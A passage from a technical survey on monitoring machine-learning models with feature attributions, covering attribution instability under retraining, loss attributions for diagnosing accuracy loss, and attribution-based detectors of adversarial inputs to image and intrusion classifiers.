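Even a change in how software records a feature can shift the attributions. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest to predict income, then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. For KernelSHAP, this is equivalent to changing the ages of both the person being explained and the people in the reference data.

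To tell real changes from random error, Patel reran the explanations on the original data and called a change large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between those runs. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the attribution of age while their predicted class stayed the same. The model's AUC, originally 0.914, never fell below 0.910. A monitor that compared the sizes of attributions could have raised an alarm about this harmless change, but one that compared feature rankings probably would not have, because the order of the features hardly changed.

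### Disagreement between attribution methods

Patel made the same changes with LIME. With SHAP, the attribution of age changed by more than random error under all six ways of grouping ages, but with LIME it did so under only two. One reason is that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeated runs.

SHAP and LIME also measure different things. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six models to predict whether a shipment would travel by air. For one shipment, most of the models gave the quantity of goods a positive attribution under SHAP and a negative one under LIME. Both signs can be correct. Suppose a model returns *x*(4 − *x*), and *x* is 3. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley value is 3, because the prediction rises from 0 to 3. But the slope at *x* = 3 is −2, so LIME gives a negative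 number.

Methods within the Shapley family can disagree too, because they fill in absent features differently. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions on financial, medical and census data, and none was best on every measure. The version that sets absent features to zero did best on a test of how quickly removing the top features made a model less certain. However, its rankings did not match those of the versions that fill in absent features from real data.

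Agreement between attribution methods doesn't show which one is right. For monitoring, using the same method consistently is more important than finding the right one, so an operator who switches methods should recompute the reference attributions.

### Retraining without any loss

Suppose two features are almost identical, such as a tumour's perimeter and its area after rescaling. Three models could return 4*x*₁, 4*x*₂ or 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ and make nearly the same predictions. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, their attributions are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). If an operator replaces the first model with the second, a monitor that still uses the old reference attributions will detect a large shift, although nothing has gone wrong.

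Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can avoid this problem. If two equally good models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, a ranking that stays the same after retraining must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. They also give a formula for how often the order changes. If the importance of two features differs by Δ on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of σ across retrained models, then the chance that a new model reverses their usual order is about

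$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With Δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.04, the chance is 31%. With Δ = 0.08, it is 2%. The formula matched the data well when Δ was at least half of σ, and overestimated reversals when it was smaller.

On breast cancer data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. So correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally important.

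The table uses the same data to compare the effects of retraining and random error in SHAP. It shows the share of the 435 feature pairs that changed order in more than 10% of comparisons.

| What varied | Share of pairs that often changed order |
|---|---|
| Reference rows, 200 per run, one neural network | 4% |
| Reference rows, 50 per run, one neural network | 11% |
| Retrained boosted trees, same test data | 23% |
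| Retrained boosted trees, different test data | 37% |
| Retrained neural networks | 87% |

Retraining mattered far more than the choice of reference rows, though different test data probably account for part of the 87%. The data set has only 569 patients, so models trained on it can differ a lot. Hwang and colleagues, who looked at individual predictions instead of global importance, found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on small data sets and less on large ones.

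Boosted trees can exaggerate small differences between correlated features, according to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), by the same researchers as *The Attribution Impossibility*. Each tree corrects the errors left by earlier trees. If the first tree happens to use perimeter instead of area, perimeter tends to be slightly better at reducing the remaining errors, so later trees are more likely to use it again.

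The amount of variation differs widely between tasks. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) compared SHAP rankings from models trained with different seeds and found an average correlation of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. Balfaqih and Arief retrained their freight models 20 times on different splits of the data and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 for tree-based models. Most of the changes were among unimportant features, and the top five were fairly stable. However, different types of model typically shared only about three of their top five features, even though their average accuracies differed by no more than four percentage points.

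Retraining can also look like drift. On the synthetic card data in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, the average distance between consecutive months' global importance values rose from 0.012 with a fixed model to 0.037 with a model retrained every month. An operator who set an alarm threshold using the fixed model would probably get repeated alarms after starting monthly retraining. Some of the extra movement may be genuine, because each new model learned from more data.

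### Resetting the baseline

An operator needs to know how much attributions normally vary between equally good models. One way to find out, and then to set a new baseline, is as follows:

1. Save a fixed set of inputs to explain and a fixed set of reference rows.
2. Train several copies of the current model that differ only in their random seed, and check on labelled data that they are about equally accurate.
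3. Calculate each feature's global importance in every copy, and its standard deviation *s* across the copies.
4. Before releasing a new version, calculate its global importance on the same inputs. Compare its difference from the old version with *s*√2, the typical difference between two copies.
5. If the new version is acceptable, use it to recompute the reference attributions, and compare its live attributions only with those.

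If *s* is 0.05, two equally good models will typically differ by about 0.07. A difference of 0.10 is unremarkable, but a difference of 0.30 is worth investigating even if accuracy hasn't changed. The estimate of *s* is uncertain by about 35% with five copies and about 16% with 20.

The copies must differ in ways that can affect the attributions. Some boosted-tree settings involve no randomness, so every seed produces the same model. In that case, the operator can train each copy on a different random sample of the training data, which also gives some idea of how much new data might change the model. For neural networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the random initial weights affected explanations more than the order of the training data, so the seed should control those weights.

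Step 4 has to come before step 5. If the new model was trained on faulty or poisoned data, resetting the baseline first would make that model's behaviour the standard for later comparisons, which would then not reveal the problem.

Monitoring the summed attributions of correlated features also helps, since the total in the tumour example is 4 for all three models. Averaging attributions over many models is another option. Caraker and colleagues combined up to 30 varied models, which raised a measure of agreement between repeated runs on the breast cancer data from 0.376 to 0.925. But the monitored attributions must come from the model in service. If that model uses only *x*₂ and the feed for *x*₂ fails, an average over models that mostly use *x*₁ will understate the problem.

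### Whether stable attributions are accurate

A method that gave every feature the same attribution would be perfectly stable but uninformative, so fidelity needs a separate test. The usual test replaces the highest-ranked features with uninformative values and measures how much the prediction changes. If the ranking is accurate, replacing these features should change the prediction much more than replacing random ones.

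Balfaqih and Arief replaced five features with their averages. The predicted probability changed by an average of 18.3 percentage points when the five were SHAP's top features, 16.3 when they were LIME's, and 4.7 when they were chosen at random. Most of the features were yes-or-no indicators, which can't take an average value, but using randomly drawn actual values gave similar results. All six models passed the test, although they ranked the features differently. Attributions that change after retraining can therefore still be faithful, because the models rely on different features.

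Ozechi ran this kind of test over time in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, using the isolation forest and card transactions described earlier. The trees in an isolation forest split the data at random, and the forest scores a transaction as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. The attributions came from ExIFFI, a method designed for isolation forests and unrelated to SHAP. ExIFFI follows a transaction through each tree and gives a feature more credit when a split on that feature leaves fewer training examples with the transaction. A split that cuts 1,000 examples to 10 gets a weight of 100, and one that cuts them to 500 gets a weight of 2.

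Ozechi measured the fidelity of the attributions by replacing the five features with the highest attributions in each transaction with their medians from the training period, then recording the relative change in the model's score. For the fixed model, the average change fell from 3.49% in the first of four periods to 3.17% in the last, a 9.1% drop in measured fidelity. Feature rankings in adjacent periods had correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so a monitor that tracked rankings would probably not have raised an alarm, even though the model's performance was also falling.

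The fall in measured fidelity doesn't necessarily mean that the attributions became less accurate. Suppose a model returns *x*₁ + *x*₂ and the baseline is zero. Replacing the top feature with zero cuts the prediction by 80% at the input (4, 1) but by only 60% at (3, 2), although the Shapley values are exact at both inputs. The test gives a lower result whenever the model's decision depends more evenly on its features. The attributions in Ozechi's data also became more evenly spread, from the equivalent of 206 features in the first period to 222 in the last.

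The decline is also small compared with the variation between periods. For one of four models retrained on more recent data, measured fidelity fell by 13% from one period to the next and then rose by 6%. Still, all five models ended 3.5% to 10.7% lower than they began.

Ozechi also tested whether old explanations still applied to an updated model. In each period, the fixed model's top five features affected the updated model's score 72% to 77% as much as the updated model's own top five did, and about 14 to 16 times as much as random features did. The gap between the two top-five sets did not widen over the four periods, which suggests that it came mostly from retraining and not from accumulating drift. Retraining a model on the original data with a new seed would test this directly. The updated models also kept learning from the older data, so old explanations might transfer less well to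 a model trained only on recent transactions.

The study covers one data set, one type of model and four periods, so it can't establish how quickly fidelity usually declines. But operators can repeat its test without labels, because it requires only the inputs, the model and its attributions. Stable rankings are evidence that a model still gives its features a similar order of importance, but the original ranking may have been inaccurate, and the top features may now have less effect on the model's output.

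## Can attributions identify the feature behind a loss of accuracy?

The attributions described so far divide up a model's prediction among its features, so they can show which features changed the output but not which ones made it wrong. To find the source of an error, one can instead use loss attributions, which divide up the loss function's score of how wrong the prediction is.

### Dividing up the error

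The calculation uses the same Shapley rule as before, but *v*(*S*) is now the model's loss. For a case with input *x* and outcome *y*,

$$v(S) = E\bigl[L\bigl(f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}),\, y\bigr)\bigr]$$

where *L* is the loss, the features in *S* have their actual values and the others take values from the reference data. A negative loss attribution means that the feature made the prediction more accurate, and a positive one means that it made the prediction less accurate.

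The earlier example of pure concept shift shows how this differs from a prediction attribution. The model predicts 3*x*₁ + *x*₂, which matches the outcome until the outcome changes to *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. Suppose each feature is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the input (1, −1), the model predicts 2 both before and after the shift, but the outcome changes from 2 to −2.

| Features with their actual values | Mean squared error before (outcome 2) | Mean squared error after (outcome −2) |
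|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 14 |
| *x*₁ only | 2 | 26 |
| *x*₂ only | 18 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 16 |

Before the change, *x*₁ reduces the error by 12 if it joins first (from 14 to 2) and by 18 if *x*₂ is already there (from 18 to 0), so its loss attribution is −15. After the change, it increases the error by 12 or by 6, so its loss attribution is 9. Averaging over all four possible inputs gives:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ |
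|---|---|---|
| Average size of prediction attribution | 3 → 3 | 1 → 1 |
| Average loss attribution | −18 → −6 | −2 → −6 |

The prediction attributions stay the same because they don't depend on the outcome. The loss attribution of *x*₁ rises by 12 and that of *x*₂ falls by 4, and the net rise of 8 equals the increase in the model's mean squared error. (The two match exactly only if the average error with every feature filled in, here 20, stays the same.)

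An operator can plot each feature's average loss attribution by week and look for a rise, but only after the outcomes have arrived. The rise therefore appears at the same time as the drop in accuracy, so loss attributions can help diagnose a failure but can't give early warning of one.

Attributions can also point to the wrong feature. In Google's XOR example, a change in *x*₂ makes every prediction wrong, but the model doesn't use *x*₂, so the loss attribution of *x*₂ is zero. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss attribution of *x*₁ rises from −0.5 to 0.5, although *x*₁ hasn't changed. An engineer could tell from this that relying on *x*₁ now increases the loss, but not that the change in *x*₂ is the cause.

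Loss attributions identify features that a model relies on too much, but they can miss features that it should rely on more. In the concept-shift example, the outcome now depends three times as strongly on *x*₂ as before, so a retrained model should give *x*₂ more weight, yet the loss attribution of *x*₂ improved.

Checking the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions, helps with both problems. In the concept-shift example, the residual changes from 0 to 2*x*₂ − 2*x*₁, which depends on both features. *Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) develops Shapley-based measures for checking residuals and demonstrates them on a simulated model with 50 features, where one feature's effect gradually fades to zero while another's grows.

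### Hospital procedures

Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known test of loss attributions on records of 147,000 hospital procedures, in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*. They used the first year of data to train a tree-based model that predicted each procedure's duration from 2,185 features, then simulated the model's deployment over the next three years.

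Partway through the simulated deployment, the researchers swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13 to mimic a typical data pipeline bug. The problem was not visible in the model's overall error, but the loss attribution of the room 6 feature changed clearly when the swap began. Such a fault can easily have little effect on overall error. If the two rooms handled 2% of procedures and the error on those rose by a fifth, the overall error would rise by only 0.4%. A monitor that tested each input feature separately could also miss the swap if the two rooms were equally busy, because the share of procedures recorded in each would stay the same.

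The other two problems were real, and the researchers had not known about them. The loss attribution of the general anaesthesia feature spiked early in the deployment period because a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures.

The remaining problem was a gradual concept shift. The feature for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, reduced the model's error at first but became less useful and eventually increased it. Lundberg and colleagues traced this to changes in technology and staffing that had altered how long ablation took, a treatment for the condition that destroys small areas of heart tissue. The upward trend in error had a p-value of 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, or about 10⁻¹⁵ after a Bonferroni correction for 2,185 features, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

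These findings are good evidence that loss attributions can locate faults that do not show up in overall error. But the study did not set an alarm threshold or count false alarms, and someone has to choose which of 2,185 plots to look at. The setting was also favourable, because a hospital knows how long a procedure took as soon as it ends.

TreeSHAP can explain a model's loss only if it treats the features as independent, as interventional Shapley values do. The SHAP software library includes a monitoring plot designed mainly for loss attributions, but its documentation still describes the function as preliminary.

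### Guessing the cause from prediction attributions

Some systems use ordinary prediction attributions to look for the cause of errors. *DriftGuard* (2026), a framework for supply-chain forecasts, compares each feature's average SHAP value before and after a shift and treats a large increase as a sign that the feature is causing the error.

However, a higher average SHAP value means only that the feature is pushing forecasts up. If a shop runs more promotions, the promotion feature will raise the forecasts, but the error won't change if sales rise by the same amount. The method also fails in the concept-shift example, where both features have an average SHAP value of zero before and after the change, even though the model becomes much worse.

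In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) tested how well changes in attributions identify the features behind a loss of accuracy, and proposed an alternative that also works without live labels.

### Borrowing labels from the reference data

Their method, explanatory performance estimation (XPE), works as follows:

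1. Match live inputs to reference inputs so that the total distance between the pairs is as small as possible. This is an optimal transport problem, originally the problem of moving goods at the lowest total cost.
2. Give each live input the known label of its matched reference input.
3. Calculate the model's loss on the reference input, then replace some of its features with their live values and calculate the loss again. Repeat this for different sets of features.
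4. Use the Shapley rule to divide the total change in loss among the features.

Suppose the model is 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ and the reference data contain (0, 0) with outcome 0 and (4, 2) with outcome 14, so the model predicts both outcomes correctly. A sensor fault then adds 1 to every value, so the live inputs are (1, 1) and (5, 3). Matching (1, 1) with (0, 0) and (5, 3) with (4, 2) gives a total squared distance of 4, compared with 44 for the opposite pairing, so the method chooses the correct pairs.

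For (1, 1), the borrowed outcome is 0 and the prediction is 4, so the estimated squared error is 16. Shifting only *x*₁ gives an error of 9, and shifting only *x*₂ gives an error of 1. The Shapley rule therefore assigns 12 of the 16 to *x*₁ and 4 to *x*₂. Both features shifted by the same amount, but *x*₁ accounts for more of the error because it has a larger weight in the model.

The estimate is right only if the outcomes stayed the same. If the sensors were working and both quantities had actually risen by 1, the outcome for (1, 1) might now be 4, and the model would have no error. The method would still report 16, since it would receive the same inputs.

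Decker and colleagues call a shift label-preserving if it changes the inputs but leaves the outcomes alone. More precisely, suppose a function *T* turns reference inputs into live ones. The shift is ε-approximately label-preserving if, for every reference input *x*, the probability of any set of outcomes differs by at most ε between *x* before the shift and *T*(*x*) after it. If the loss always lies between −1 and 1, the true average loss 𝓛 and the estimate then satisfy

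$$|\mathcal{L} - \widehat{\mathcal{L}}| \le 2\varepsilon$$

Both averages use the same predictions and differ only in the probabilities of the outcomes. Moving a probability of ε from an outcome with a loss of −1 to one with a loss of 1 changes the average by 2ε, the largest change possible within the limit. If the shift changes each machine's chance of failure by at most 3 percentage points, for example from 20% to between 17% and 23%, then ε is 0.03 and the estimate is off by at most 0.06. For an error rate, the loss is 0 or 1, so the estimate is off by at most 0.03.

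The bound assumes that the matching recovers *T* correctly, which is difficult with many features or few examples. It also doesn't cover the cross-entropy loss in the paper's image experiments, because that loss can exceed 1.

XPE assumes that a shift preserves labels, which differs from the assumption of stable outcomes under covariate shift. In Leest and colleagues' music service example, XPE suits the software fault that sets activity to zero, because the fault leaves the labels unchanged. A real fall in listening does not preserve the labels, so methods that assume stable outcomes suit that case.

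For classifiers, Decker and colleagues also offer a version that needs no borrowed labels. It divides the change in the model's uncertainty, rather than its loss, among the features. This can work better when a shift changes the outcomes, but it can't identify which features make a model confidently wrong.

### How well attribution differences locate harm

Decker and colleagues trained small neural networks on four sets of images and simulated eight kinds of camera fault or environmental change, such as fog and spatter on the lens. They had the original version of every damaged image, so they could restore 64 pixels at a time and measure how much the model's true loss fell. A good attribution method should give high scores to the pixels whose restoration reduces the loss most. For each set of images, the table shows the lowest and highest of the eight average correlations between the scores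 and the actual reduction in loss.

| Images | Differences in SHAP values | SHAP values of pixels that had shifted | XPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01 to 0.32 | −0.04 to 0.31 | 0.45 to 0.82 |
| Fashion items | 0.00 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.09 | 0.58 to 0.82 |
| Organs | 0.01 to 0.12 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 0.27 to 0.81 |
| Chest X-rays | −0.01 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.25 to 0.79 |

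Differences in SHAP values were therefore a poor way to identify which pixels were reducing the model's accuracy. The common rule of thumb of selecting pixels that were both important and shifted did no better, since a model may rely on a pixel and still tolerate the change in it.

This test measures how well a method locates harmful features. A monitor could detect a change in every damaged batch and still fail to identify the harmful pixels. The comparison also favours XPE, because both XPE and the test measure how the loss changes when features return to their earlier values. The method based on SHAP differences uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones. The faults were also designed to preserve the labels, and the matching gave more than 85% of the damaged images the correct label.

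In a separate test, Decker and colleagues removed the 5% of pixels with the highest scores and retrained the model to see whether the same faults would still harm it. On the digits, removing the pixels XPE scored highest left 37% of the original harm, while removing those with the largest SHAP differences raised the harm to 212% of its original level. On the chest X-rays, removing the pixels XPE scored highest left 96% of the harm.

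XPE did much worse on tabular data, where most attribution monitors operate. Decker and colleagues took four data sets, deleted a quarter of the values in one column and filled the gaps with the column's average. They then correlated each method's score for that column with the true change in loss across 500 test cases. The correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.10 for differences in SHAP values and from 0.03 to 0.43 for XPE, and seven of XPE's eight results were 0.12 or lower. With 500 independent cases, chance typically produces correlations of about 0.04 in either direction. XPE's correlation was higher than that of SHAP differences in all eight comparisons, but apart from the 0.43 for one neural network, its scores were little help in identifying which cases the missing values had harmed.

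Results were more encouraging in an audio experiment, where the model had been trained to recognise spoken digits using only men's voices. As Decker and colleagues increased the proportion of women in the test data, XPE attributed more of the harm to the frequencies that distinguish men's and women's voices, while the SHAP-based attributions barely changed. Decker and colleagues matched recordings using the network's internal activations because each recording had more than 50,000 input values.

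### Causes outside the model's inputs

A model may fail because the outcomes changed, or because a variable it doesn't use changed. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Why did the Model Fail?* that attributions to input features can't identify either cause. They instead divide the change in performance among the processes that generate the data, such as the distribution of patients' ages or the way vital signs depend on age.

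One method estimates how the model would perform if only some of the processes that generate the data had changed, by giving more weight to older cases that resemble the new data. It repeats this for each set of processes, then uses the Shapley rule to divide the total change in performance among them. Suppose a model predicts *x*, the outcome is *x* plus noise, and *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Later the mean of *x* rises to 2 and the outcome becomes 2*x* plus noise. The new inputs alone would not change the mean squared error, and the new relation alone would add 1 to it, but together they add 5. The method assigns 2 to the inputs and 3 to the relation.

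Identifying the feature behind a loss of accuracy requires outcomes for some live cases and a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. The graph is needed because different causes can have identical effects on performance. Suppose a model predicts half of *x*, and the means of *x* and the outcome both rise from 0 to 2. In one case *x* causes the outcome, and in another the outcome causes *x*, as an illness causes a symptom. The model's mean squared error rises by 1 in both cases, but the change began with *x* in the first and with the outcome in the second. In general, no one can determine the direction of causation from observational data alone.

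Zhang and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. They trained it on hospitals in the Midwestern United States, after removing some of the older patients, and tested it on 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise to age. When they added older Midwestern patients to the training data, the gap in performance between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the Southern patients alone or on both regions' data together.

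The result shows how an attribution can guide a repair, though the researchers had created part of the problem and knew that age should matter. Decker and colleagues object that operators can't obtain complete causal knowledge in practice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using a wrong causal graph may attribute the loss of accuracy to more processes than necessary.

Harm may also be concentrated in a few groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes SHIFT, a framework that searches for subgroups where performance has declined sharply over time or between sites. Its developers recommend that experts in the field set the minimum subgroup size and the minimum decline that matter, because these thresholds determine what the search can find.

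### Explaining a change in predictions

A more modest goal is to explain why the average prediction has changed, without assessing whether the predictions are right. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this change to changes in the make-up of subgroups, without labels or a causal graph.

| Method | Live outcomes needed? | Main assumption | What it divides up | Among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
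| Loss attributions | Yes | Independent features (for TreeSHAP) | Loss on each case | Input features |
| XPE (Decker and colleagues) | No | The shift preserves labels | Estimated change in loss | Input features |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Known causal graph | Change in average loss | Data-generating processes |
| ShapShift (Bewley and colleagues) | No | A small tree captures the shift | Change in average prediction | Subgroup proportions |

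Suppose a bank uses a decision tree that gives approval scores of 0.2 to unemployed applicants, 0.5 to employed applicants earning under $50,000, and 0.9 to other employed applicants. The share of applicants who are employed rises from 60% to 80%, and the share of employed applicants who earn under $50,000 falls from 50% to 25%. The average score rises from 0.50 to 0.68. Changing only employment would raise it to 0.60, and changing only incomes would raise it to 0.56. The Shapley rule assigns 0.11 of the increase to employment and 0.07 to incomes.

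This is more specific than a feature attribution because it describes how the applicants have changed as well as which features were involved. For a model with many trees, ShapShift analyses each tree separately and uses the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a new tree and analyses that.

Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 differences between US states and years in census data. For every type of model, it left less than 6% of the change in predictions unexplained on average. They also changed the data to match the explanations and compared the explanations with the resulting changes in neural networks' average predictions. The median correlation was 0.998 for ShapShift, compared with 0.875 and 0.755 for two methods based on optimal transport that they had adapted for the task.

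In one example, a model's predicted rate of malignant breast tumours fell by 25 percentage points between early and later cases. ShapShift attributed most of the fall to an increase in samples with a low score for normal nucleoli, small structures inside the cell nucleus. This result doesn't show whether the tumours were different or the clinic had changed which patients it tested, as Bewley and colleagues note. It also doesn't show whether the later predictions were more or less accurate.

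## Can attributions reveal an adversarial input?

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model err. A fraudster might change a few details of a payment so that a fraud model accepts it, or someone might adjust the pixels of a photograph so that a classifier mistakes a car for a cat. If the original input is *x* and its correct class is *y*, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

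$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert < \varepsilon$$

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest change allowed. The model itself stays the same, unlike in poisoning.

Small changes can add up across many features. Suppose a model has 1,000 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a weight of 1 or −1, and flags any input whose weighted sum is above zero. If an attacker moves every feature of a flagged input by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 10, for example from 5 to −5. The model then no longer flags the input, though no feature has changed noticeably.

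A slight change is harder to define in tabular data than in images. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) points out that methods for altering images ignore the structure of tables, and that measures of image similarity don't carry over. A fraudster can change a payment's amount but not the account's age, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between "renter" and "owner".

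### Why the attributions might look unusual

In the linear model above, each attribution also moves by only 0.01, so the attributions look as normal as the inputs do. Attributions are more useful when the model processes the altered input differently from ordinary ones.

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, expect adversarial inputs to have unusual attributions because some features are easier to alter than others. An attacker can't remove a car's wheels from a photograph without changing it a lot, but can change the faint patterns that a model also uses to recognise cars. The model's wrong answer should then depend unusually heavily on such patterns. When Fidel et al. altered a picture of a car so that a model classified it as a cat, the attributions looked partly like those of a normal car and partly like those of a normal cat. They call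 their interpretation of this example speculative.

*ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) found that attributions were more spread out for altered images than for ordinary ones. The paper suggests that attacks push images into regions where the model's output is unstable, so that many pixels can affect it.

Some changes in attributions only reflect the change in the prediction. In *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025), which is about recognising types of radio signal, Shapley values fell and more of them became negative as the attack grew stronger. If the values explain the score for the correct class, their sum has to fall because the attack lowers that score, and the score itself could then give a detector as much information.

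### Single inputs and streams

The monitors described so far compare many live predictions with many reference predictions, which works poorly when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are attacks, and each attack raises one attribution by two standard deviations. The average attribution then rises by only 0.02 standard deviations. With *n* inputs, the standard error of the average is 1/√*n* standard deviations, so the rise equals three standard errors when √*n* is 150 and *n* is 22,500. In general, if a share *p* of inputs are attacks and each moves the attribution by *d* standard deviations,

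$$n = \left(\frac{3}{p\,d}\right)^2$$

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Inputs needed (*d* = 2) | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | about 23 |
| 1% | 22,500 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 2.25 million | 2,250 |
| 0.01% | 225 million | 22,500 |

These figures assume that the operator knows the reference average exactly. If the reference sample is only as large as the live one, both must be twice the stated size. When attacks are ten times rarer, ten times as many get through before the change in the average can be detected, so rare attacks call for checks on individual inputs.

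A single attribution is rarely enough to reveal an adversarial input. If attributions are normally distributed and the operator sets a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs, a detector catches only 37% of attacks that raise one attribution by two standard deviations. If an attack raises four independent attributions by two standard deviations each, a detector that adds them up catches 95% at the same false positive rate.

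The operator can also monitor the stream by counting how many inputs the single-input detector flags. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the share flagged rises from 1% to 1.94%, and that rise equals three standard errors after about 1,000 inputs. Monitoring the average of the same four attributions instead would take about 5,600 inputs.

### Two early detectors

Fidel and colleagues built their detector as follows:

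1. Alter images with a variety of attack methods, settings and target classes, and keep the ones that fool the model.
2. For ordinary and altered images alike, compute SHAP values for the neurons in the network's second-to-last layer instead of for the pixels. These neurons respond to high-level patterns. Each has one SHAP value per class, so 64 neurons and ten classes give 640 values.
3. Train a second neural network to tell the two kinds of image apart from these values.

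They tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The AUC was 0.967 on MNIST and 0.966 on CIFAR-10, and they report high detection rates for most attacks at a false positive rate of 5%.

The detector was tested on unseen attacks by leaving one combination of attack method and size measure out of its training data at a time. The AUC was almost the same, at 0.973 and 0.965. But the detector could still train on the same attack method with a different size measure, so some of the unseen attacks were probably similar to ones it had seen.

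Yang and colleagues used leave-one-out attributions. Like Meta's, these replace one feature at a time with a fixed value and measure the change in the model's score. In the earlier model 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, the leave-one-out attributions at (1, 1) are 5 and 3. They add up to 8, although the prediction is 6, because each attribution includes the whole product term. The Shapley values, 4 and 2, split that term between the two features.

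The detector measures the spread of these attributions by their interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the middle half of an image's attributions lies between −0.01 and 0.02, the range is 0.03. A simple version flags an image when the range exceeds a threshold. The full version, ML-LOO, also calculates the range for neurons in the network's middle layers and uses a logistic regression to combine the results. This regression must be trained on examples of attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so computing its attributions takes about 3,000 model evaluations.

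Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For each of six attacks, they used 1,000 altered images and their originals. The table shows the share of attacks detected for one CIFAR-10 model when ML-LOO was trained on the attack being tested and when it was trained only on the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack.

| Attack | Same attack, 1% false positives | Same attack, 5% | C&W only, 1% | C&W only, 5% |
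|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 86% | 98% | – | – |
| DeepFool | 89% | 96% | 72% | 96% |
| Boundary | 92% | 99% | 82% | 97% |
| JSMA | 46% | 82% | 45% | 91% |
| PGD | 96% | 98% | 21% | 48% |
| FGSM | 82% | 99% | 4% | 14% |

For attacks it had trained on, ML-LOO usually outperformed three detectors that don't use attributions. At a 1% false positive rate, ML-LOO caught 86% of C&W attacks on this model, while the best of the three caught 57%.

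The detector trained on C&W worked well on DeepFool, Boundary and JSMA, but not on PGD or FGSM. This is probably because C&W and those three attacks all look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class, though they measure size differently, and so tend to stop just past the boundary between two classes. PGD and FGSM change the image by up to a fixed limit, which can take it much further. The other detectors did just as badly on FGSM, catching 4% to 7% of its adversarial images at a 1% false positive rate.

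A detector with a high AUC can still miss most attacks at a low false-positive rate. On one CIFAR-100 model, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.958 for the C&W attack but detected only 7% of cases at 1% false positives, and 88% at 10% false positives. When C&W attacks varied in how confident they made the model in its wrong answer, ML-LOO detected only 25% at 1% false positives, even after training on such attacks, compared with 4% for the best of the other detectors.

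In *PASA*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) later tested a simplified ML-LOO that measures the spread of integrated gradients only at the input and sets its threshold without examples of attacks. Its average AUC (0.5 is chance) was 0.90 on MNIST but only 0.51 and 0.61 on two CIFAR-10 models. The result shows that the spread of attributions alone is not a reliable sign of an attack, though it doesn't show how the full version would have done.

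Bhusal and colleagues' detector, PASA, adds random noise to an input and measures how much the model's output and attributions change. The noise affected altered images more than ordinary ones on MNIST but less on CIFAR-10, so the detector has to learn what is normal for each data set. PASA's average AUC was 0.80 on the first of two CIFAR-10 models and 0.93 on the second. For the first model, the change in output alone was a better signal than the change in attributions alone. For the second, the attributions alone did almost as well as both signals together. They describe PASA as needing only ordinary inputs, but they chose the amount of noise by checking which setting detected attacks best.

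### Network intrusion and fraud

Attackers try to make malicious network traffic look harmless to intrusion detectors. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on traffic from 105 internet-connected devices, such as sensors and appliances. They computed SHAP attributions for 39 features and trained an autoencoder on the attributions of unaltered traffic only. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and this one should rebuild unusual attributions badly. The detector flags an input when the rebuilding error exceeds the 99th percentile for unaltered traffic.

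| | SHAP-based detector | Comparison detector |
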